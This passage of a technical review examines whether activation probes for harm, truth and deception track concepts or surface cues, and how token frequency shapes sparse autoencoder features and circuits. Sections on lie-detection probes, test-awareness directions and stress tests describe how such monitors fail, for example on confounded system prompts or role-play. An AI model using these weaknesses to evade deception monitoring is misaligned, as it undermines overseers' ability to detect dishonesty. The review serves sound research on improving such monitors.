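| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 55.8% | 55.7% | 75.3% | 62.3% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% | 79.1% |

The probe beats every baseline on every property. But the world-effect column is weak evidence against word cues, because its labels depend on the literal verb. "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user means to book one, so a probe that detects verbs should do well. On the other 147 requests, the probe still clearly leads, with 70% accuracy against 53% to 56% for the baselines.

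The probe uses something that the baselines lack, but misleading words lower its accuracy too. It predicted all three properties correctly for 94.0% of ordinary requests and 60.5% of misleading ones.

Other studies also find that probes outperform text-based classifiers, with exceptions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation data. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes for reasoning steps beat the best text-only classifier overall, but not at detecting when a model breaks a problem into parts, a step that models announce with stock phrases.

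If a probe beats a baseline, that shows only that the probe has information the baseline couldn't extract from the text. A stronger text classifier might match the probe, so a sentence-embedding model is a stricter comparison than word counts. The extra information also may not be the intended concept.

### Rewording the input

If a probe detects truth, it should give "Paris is the capital of France" about the same score however someone phrases it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, examined how well true and false statements remain separable as their form becomes less familiar. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. For a text with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$,

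$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is used as a proxy for a statement's distance from the training text, which is usually secret. For OLMo, whose training text is public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that perplexity is closely related to how often a statement's word sequences occur in that text.

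They then fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity. On simple true and false statements, the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B were −0.43 and −0.46 for two trained probes, and −0.64 for a method that asks the model whether a statement is true. All three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96. The nonlinear probe's slope was −0.47 on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), −0.77 on OpenBookQA (science questions) and −1.76 on MMLU (exam questions). Across models, it ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B.

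The signs of these slopes are more reliable than their sizes. The paper calls them standardized, but a slope between two standardized variables is a correlation, so it can't be below −1. Elsewhere, the paper gives −0.53 for the same model and probe on MMLU.

The experiment measures sensitivity to form in general. Yoda's word order keeps nearly all the words, so a classifier that used only word counts would hardly be affected, yet AUC fell there too. Typos break up tokens, so the model may no longer recognize the word. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, so the decline shows that truth became harder to read from the hidden states, not that an existing probe had relied on the old wording. Translation replaced almost every word without measurably raising perplexity, but it lowered AUC more than the other changes would predict. Negation had no effect on the nonlinear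 probe.

Wang and colleagues used two edits that come closer to separating the effect of words from that of phrasing. First, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words but kept the sentence structure, so a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts. The table shows how often the probes still flagged the harmless prompts based on AdvBench as harmful.

| Model | Harmful words replaced | Replaced and rephrased |
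|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The prompts in the first column no longer contain the harmful words, so most of these false alarms must come from phrasing. A test of the probes on rephrased harmful prompts is missing as a control. If the probes also classified those as harmless, rephrasing may make any text resemble the harmless training examples.

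Another way to check a probe is to keep the words of an answer and change the text around them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of probes for correct answers, put openings such as "To be precise" before each answer. Probes trained on the original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on new questions whose answers had these openings. The openings therefore matter little, but the test can't rule out cues inside the answers, because it left those words unchanged.

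Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports a much larger loss, from nearly perfect separation to almost chance on paraphrased questions. But those probes distinguished a model fine-tuned on correct answers from a copy fine-tuned on wrong ones, so the result is only weak evidence about probes that separate true statements from false ones.

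A probe that passes a rewording test doesn't depend on what the edits changed. It may still depend on anything they kept the same, so a report should describe the edits and not just call them paraphrases.

### The highest-scoring words

Researchers can also run a probe on every word of a large text and list the words with the highest scores. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) does this with probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B. For employment scams, the top ten words at layer 11 included "website" and "culprit", but also "stopped" (0.96), "say" (0.94) and "top" (0.93), on a scale from 0 to 1. Shah and colleagues warn that such scores don't always match real harmfulness.

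The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their top ten words, among them "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", so what they detect is hardly specific to weapons or data theft. The training data may be the cause. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Any consistent difference in style between the two collections would help all 55 probes tell the two apart.

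"Say" may score high because of the preceding text rather than the word itself. The probe scores the hidden state at that position, which reflects both, and "say" is common in news reports about crime. Replacing "say" with "mention" in the same sentence would show how much the word contributes. A name such as "Halifax" may be on the list because of only one or two passages, so the list should include the number of times each word occurs.

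A sensible list does not guarantee a good probe. "Bomb" would top the list for a probe that detects dangerous requests, but also for one that only detects the word "bomb". The list is most useful for exposing unexpected cues, which a researcher can then test.

### Comparing inputs with the same key word

Another way to test a suspected word cue is to compare results with and without the word nearby. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3 8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the correct answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo wanted to know whether the hidden states reveal the choice before the model gives its answer.

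Jo used an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states that a researcher inserts into it. The oracle has the same weakness as a probe trained for the task, because the reasoning before the answer is full of the word "walk". Just before the answer, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 cases for unrelated texts.

Jo then sorted 110 readings from before the answer by the words near them. When the five tokens examined included "walk", the reading was "walk" in 2 of 8 cases. When they included only "drive" or "driving", it was "walk" in 5 of 8. So the oracle wasn't just repeating the words at those positions. But the wider context mattered. When only "walk" appeared within 25 tokens, the reading was "walk" in 12 of 13 cases, and when only "drive" did, it was "drive" in 3 of 6.

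These groups are so small that a 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 8 runs from about 3% to 65%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several readings come from the same response. Most readings (89 of 110) had both words nearby. For these, Jo took the majority reading for each response, which was "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 1 of 8 unrelated prompts.

Even with larger groups, a 25-token window wouldn't remove the words from the context, because the question contains both "walk" and "drive" and attention can carry them to any later position. In all six responses that ended with "drive", the majority reading was still "walk". Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking at first and sometimes corrects itself, but the oracle might also give "walk" for almost any text about this question. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

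A test set can avoid small groups by including the key words equally in both classes. XSTest does this with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, such as questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on this set and tested them on prompt types absent from training. The probes' AUC was 0.878 to 0.931 across four models, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. That classifier still scored well above chance, so matching the alarming words didn't remove every cue from the text.

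Wang and colleagues' probes, by contrast, flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Their training data paired harmful questions with ordinary instructions, so alarming words were associated with the harmful label. The two studies also used different layers and positions, but the contrast suggests that a probe depends less on particular words when its harmful and safe training examples are matched for them.

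The improvement only partly carries over to other data. Tsatsos tested the probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' lead over the text-only classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so using only those as the harmless examples would not have revealed the high false-positive rate on OR-Bench.

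### Changing the prompt template

Some probes depend on a prompt that the researcher writes. For example, to find a direction for whether a model detects that it is being tested, researchers take the difference between the average hidden states for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that suggest normal use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six wordings of each kind of prompt into 36 pairs and used the same tasks in every pair.

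Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. The choice of pair also changed the conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models is a small sample, but the pattern for a given pair was largely the same on separate halves of the test items.

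More test items can't solve this. Noël treats a comparison between models as a measurement with reliability

$$R = \frac{V}{V+N}, \qquad N = \frac{A}{k} + \frac{B}{n} + \frac{C}{kn}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance from real differences between models, and $N$ is the noise left with $k$ wording pairs and $n$ item samples. $A$ comes from differences in how models react to wordings, $B$ from differences in how they react to items, and $C$ is the remainder. With one pair, reliability stays near 0.02 regardless of the number of items. With unlimited pairs, it approaches 0.54. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough to reach the usual standard of 0.80 if models differ as much as they appear to in published scores.

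The test set's two classes also differ in format, since one consists of artificial multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. Word counts alone separate them with an AUC of 0.993, and words such as "choice" and "write" reveal the format, so a text-only baseline can't distinguish word cues from format cues here. In a variant of the random-label control, Noël also scrambled the labels used to derive published directions, and the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

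Templates matter a great deal for some deception probes too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzed 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the instructions before a conversation) accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. But *Did you lie?* (2026) found little effect from rewording the question that its probe relies on. Asking the model whether it had lied, been honest or been truthful gave median accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. The researchers trained a separate probe for each question, so the result shows that the method works with all three wordings, but not that one probe would work across them.

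Stable results across templates show that a probe doesn't depend on any single template, but it could still depend on a feature that all the templates share, such as the word "test".

### Transfer across kinds of truth

The best evidence that probes can detect more than wording is that they transfer to new subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Statements about triangles share few content words with statements about Frodo, so a probe that relied only on topic words couldn't do this.

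Shared style is harder to rule out. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced subtle biases. A word-count classifier trained on one kind of truth and tested on the others would show how much of the transfer such biases could explain.

This doesn't contradict Haller and colleagues, because a probe can work across subjects and still fail on unusual text. Ying and colleagues changed the subject but kept to ordinary English. Haller and colleagues damaged or rearranged the text without changing its subject.

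Probes also transferred poorly in some cases that have little to do with vocabulary. AUC fell to about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, and when a prompt told it to speak as a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them. A failure to transfer therefore doesn't prove that no general direction exists, because a probe trained on narrow data may not find it.

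The angle between two probes is a poor guide to transfer. Ying and colleagues got much better predictions by weighting the cosine between two weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

This measure gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Tsatsos's results agree. Further training rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 30° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011. Noël's 68° angle is therefore less worrying than the changes in the scores.

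Good transfer doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Ying and colleagues added directions to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, but the general direction slightly reduced it.

### Cues that are neither words nor format

A probe can pass every check for wording and still detect something other than its intended concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception through three tests where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it, and every probe failed at least one. In one test, the model has to answer in square brackets, but only the false answer uses them, while the true answer uses round brackets. In another, the false answer is the more likely continuation. In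 the third, the false answer matches what the model's assigned character believes.

In many lie-detection datasets, the system prompt also gives away the label. If false answers always follow an instruction to play a flat-earther and true ones follow a neutral instruction, a probe can tell them apart by detecting the instruction alone. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue by placing true and false answers after the same flat-earther prompt, and many of the probes then failed. *Position* (2026) found that deception probes often raise false alarms when a model is openly sarcastic, recites a deceptive line or translates one.

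Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the correct answer goes against an instruction. The probe passed all three of their tests, but they designed both the probe and the tests, so its success doesn't show how it would handle a cue they hadn't thought of.

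## How common tokens shape sparse autoencoder features and circuits

A sparse autoencoder finds a large set of directions, called features, in a model's hidden states. Unlike a concept probe, it needs no labels, so researchers work out afterward what each feature represents. Many features detect a single common token, partly because of the autoencoder's training objective.

### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

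The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list $z$ of activations, one per feature, none of them negative. The list is usually much longer than $h$, but most of its entries are zero. The decoder has one vector per feature and adds these vectors up, weighted by their activations, to get an approximation $\hat h$. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the standard training loss as

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

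The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is proportional to the sum of the activations, so it pushes most of them to zero. Top-k autoencoders drop this term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

Training averages the loss over running text, so a pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If a feature is active at a share $f$ of positions and lowers the loss by $g$ at each one, it lowers the average loss by $fg$. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and a legal concept occurs at one position in 10,000, a feature for "the" lowers the average loss 500 times as much as a feature for the legal concept with the same $g$. The number of features is limited, so training tends to use them for common tokens.

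This works only if $g$ is large for a token feature, which means the current token has to account for a good part of the hidden state.

### Token features in GPT-2

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, checked this by running each vocabulary token through the model alone, preceded only by the start-of-text marker, and comparing the resulting states with the last states of 38,000 longer prompts. At every layer of every model they tested, a prompt's last state had a high cosine similarity with the state of its last token alone. This is weak evidence, because even unrelated states in GPT-2 can have a high cosine similarity. But in more than 20% of prompts, the closest of all the single-token states was that of the prompt's last token, ignoring case and spaces. This was true even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The result is compatible with the large contribution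 of context that Houghton and colleagues measured, since a token's state can vary a lot between sentences and still be closest to the state of that token alone.

Dooms and Wilhelm then examined RES-JB, a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of its features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. In layer 8, 76% of features responded to at least one token fed in alone. That figure is closer to an upper limit, because a feature for medicine might also respond to "doctor" alone. Of the first 21 features in that layer, they classified nine as detectors of one token, such as "told" or "example", and four as detectors of a small group, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". A minority of the layer's features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these had more interesting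 meanings.

As expected, the autoencoders reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active features. A larger autoencoder doesn't avoid the problem. More of its features belong to one specific token, whereas in medium-sized autoencoders several related tokens often share a feature.

### A lookup vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to store the token's contribution separately. They add a table with one vector per vocabulary token, and the reconstruction at a position with token $t$ becomes

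$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t), \qquad z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

Each vector in the table starts out as the state that its token produces alone, and training then adjusts it. The features only have to account for the part of the hidden state that the table doesn't. A feature that adds the same vector at every "the" no longer lowers the error, because the table already adds that vector. The encoder is unchanged, so a researcher can compute feature activations without the table.

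Each row of the table gets few updates, as in an embedding table, so Dooms and Wilhelm trained the table with a learning rate up to 100 times the features' rate.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality. Across GPT-2's layers, they reached the final quality of ordinary autoencoders 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token. For Pythia 1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much the model's prediction loss rises, as a fraction of its normal value, when reconstructions replace the hidden states:

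| Layer | Ordinary autoencoder | With lookup table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The relative benefit shrinks with depth, which makes sense if context matters more in later layers. These Pythia autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, about a quarter as many as the GPT-2 ones, so the differences might change with longer training.

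Some of the gain may also come from the table's size. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768-dimensional states, so the table contains about 39 million numbers, while an autoencoder with 12,288 features has about 19 million weights. Comparing the autoencoder plus table with an ordinary autoencoder of the same total size would show how much the extra capacity contributes.

The evidence that the remaining features are more meaningful is weak. In a blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features per autoencoder by hand, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. Adding the table to a top-k autoencoder raised its average score from 1.7 to 3.0, but RES-JB, which has no table, averaged 2.5.

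### Whether newer autoencoders have the same problem

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B and randomly sampled 1,000 features from each. For each feature, a language model judged ten passages that strongly activate it, all from different documents. The feature passed if at least six of the passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain the ten passages.

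In the standard autoencoder, which reconstructs the state of each token, 17.2% of features passed. In an autoencoder that reconstructs the average state of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% passed. With 1,000 features, sampling error is about 2 to 3 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. Some of the standard features that failed may not be token detectors, because a feature also failed if the judge found no common rule. The judge also saw whole passages without activation values, which may favour features that describe whole passages.

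Averaging a passage's hidden states doesn't remove its wording, because the average still reflects which words the passage contains. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another version of their autoencoder to predict the average state of a neighbouring passage, where the same topic may appear in different words. They tested it by using one passage to search for another from the same document that shared at most 10% of its words. The correct passage was among the top five results for 77.0% of queries, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level autoencoder.

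Features that researchers select for their meaning can also depend on particular tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues took the 100 best candidates for reasoning features in each of several model layers and datasets, and inserted each feature's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These figures probably overstate how many features depend on tokens alone, because they include weak responses and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Gemma 3 12B had the highest share of candidates that depended on context, at 55% on one dataset, but other configurations in the same model family had fewer than 12% on that dataset.

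The problem therefore persists in autoencoders for models from 2025 and 2026, at least for open models of around 10 billion parameters. Its size depends heavily on how researchers define it. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found only 364 single-token features among the 294,912 in RES-JB, the same autoencoders that Dooms and Wilhelm studied. The first layer, before attention brings in context, contained 91% of these single-token features.

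Their definition requires that at least 60% of a feature's 20 strongest activations come from one complete word, and that the second-highest value be at least 30% below the highest. As written, the second condition excludes a perfect token detector, such as a feature with the same activation at every "the", because its two highest values are equal. The low number is therefore weak evidence against the estimate of 35% to 45%.

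### Input tokens and output tokens

A late-layer feature for "Paris" may detect that the current word is "Paris" or help predict it as the next word. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes these roles using only weights. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the input embedding table shows which tokens tend to activate it. Multiplying its decoder vector, after normalization, by the output matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely.

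Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top tokens are similar in spelling and embedding and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. One such feature has the top tokens "http", "HTTP" and "https", so many of these features are what Dooms and Wilhelm would call token features. Liu and Deng set each cutoff so that half the features in a reference layer meet it, which makes the percentages useful only for comparing layers.

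In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that recognize input tokens is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The share of features that predict output tokens starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses the same embedding table for input and output, both shares are high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. A researcher who finds a token feature late in Llama should therefore first check whether it predicts the next token.

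### Token features as faithful descriptions

A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that token features are not a failure, because the hidden state contains the current token and an accurate description of the state should include it. A dictionary without token features might be more interesting to read but less faithful to the model.

Some evidence shows that the model uses these features. Cho and colleagues selected features whose decoder vectors match a token's embedding, then subtracted each feature's contribution from the hidden state. This lowered the token's output score more than removing a random feature of similar activation did. The difference was significant in 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of a model and autoencoder. Part of this effect is automatic in models like Gemma 2, because subtracting a vector that resembles a token's output row directly lowers that token's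 score. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests against features that matched the embeddings equally well.

Attention seems to use token features too. Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each feature affects the next layer's queries and keys, which determine where attention goes. In Llama's early layers, features that detect input tokens could influence attention more than other features do. This is plausible, since the model has to identify the tokens before it can combine them.

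The reply justifies having token features, but not their number. That number depends on how often each token occurs in the autoencoder's training text, so a different text would give a different set of features for the same model. How much a single feature matters also depends on the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues removed token features in Gemma 3 1B and compared each token's rank among the model's possible outputs, read from the same layer, before and after the removal. The token roughly kept its rank for 91% of features from one family of autoencoders and 68% from another. The lookup table is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps the information about the token and leaves the features free to represent other things.

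### Token frequency and circuits

Token frequency can also mislead researchers who look for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that can perform a task. Researchers who find different circuits for two kinds of input often conclude that the model processes them by different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference by changing only token frequency.

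The task was to copy a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". All tokens in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, and the bands were matched for word length. The search algorithm, ACDC, goes through the connections between attention heads and feed-forward networks, replaces the signal on each one with the signal from a scrambled prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times per band and three times on a mixture of all bands for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

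In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for the rarest band of tokens contained 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Circuits for rarer tokens scored 92.1% when tested on more common ones, but circuits for common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. At first sight, these results suggest that the model has special circuitry for rare tokens.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that appeared in only one. Connections that serve one band should help mainly on that band. In Pythia 1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points, or 97% as much, on the others. In the other models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 96% as large. Only 1% to 2% of the added connections appeared in all three runs for their band. Common-token circuits may score poorly on rare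 tokens because they are smaller, so the result doesn't require a separate mechanism.

In a more direct test that didn't use circuits, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the end of one prompt with the state from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

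To check that their method can detect different mechanisms when they exist, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. In these models, the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. On a second task for the Pythia models, choosing between "is" and "are", the circuits again differed in structure but worked across frequency bands. Rare-token circuits were not consistently larger on this task, so that part of the copying result doesn't generalize.

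Token frequency did affect how early the model settled on its prediction, which happened at 78% to 90% of its depth for rare tokens and at 61% to 72% for common ones. The difference was larger in bigger models. Comparing common and rare tokens at one fixed layer could therefore mean comparing finished predictions with unfinished ones.

The study covers models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and two simple tasks. It treats each attention head and feed-forward network as a unit, so it does not show whether features inside these components specialize by frequency.

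### Deciding whether a feature is more than a token detector

The most activating passages are a poor basis for this decision, because they show only where a feature is strongest. It is better to begin with all its activations on a large text. Split the text in half, compute the feature's average activation $\bar z(t)$ for each token $t$ on one half, and use these averages to predict its activations $z_i$ on the other half:

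$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(z_i - \bar z(t_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average over all tokens. A feature that is equally active at every "wait" and nowhere else has an $R^2$ of 1. If it is active at only a fifth of them, $R^2$ falls to about 0.2, so context decides most of its behaviour. Using separate halves matters because a token that occurs once would otherwise predict itself perfectly. If $R^2$ is high, list the tokens with the highest averages. A feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" has a high $R^2$ too, but it groups tokens by meaning.

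The next step is to separate the word from the concept. Wang and colleagues did this with rewritten passages. For backtracking, "wait" can mark a change of plan, but it can also just ask someone to stay by a door, and a person can change plans without saying "wait". Testing both cases gives four possible results:

| | Inactive when the concept appears without the word | Active when the concept appears without the word |
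|---|---|---|
| Active on the word without the concept | token detector | mixed feature, for which the word is one of several cues |
| Inactive on the word without the concept | detector of the word in one kind of context | concept feature |

The threshold for counting a feature as active should be set using unrelated text. Wang and colleagues set it so that at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents exceeded it. The rewritten passages should also avoid favouring one autoencoder. For backtracking, Wang and colleagues report 66% detection for passage averages and less than 5% for token-level features. This difference partly reflects the choice of words, because they had removed the words that activated the token-level features.

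The last step is to test whether the model uses the part of the feature that depends on context. Let $w$ be the feature's decoder vector. Instead of removing the feature, replace its activation at each position with the average for the token there:

$$h' = h + \big(\bar z(t) - z\big)\,w.$$

If removing the feature clearly changes the model's predictions but this replacement doesn't, the model uses the feature only as a token detector. If both change the predictions, the context-dependent part also matters. Cho and colleagues found that the effect of removing a token feature varies between autoencoders, so researchers should check the result on a second autoencoder before attributing it to the model.
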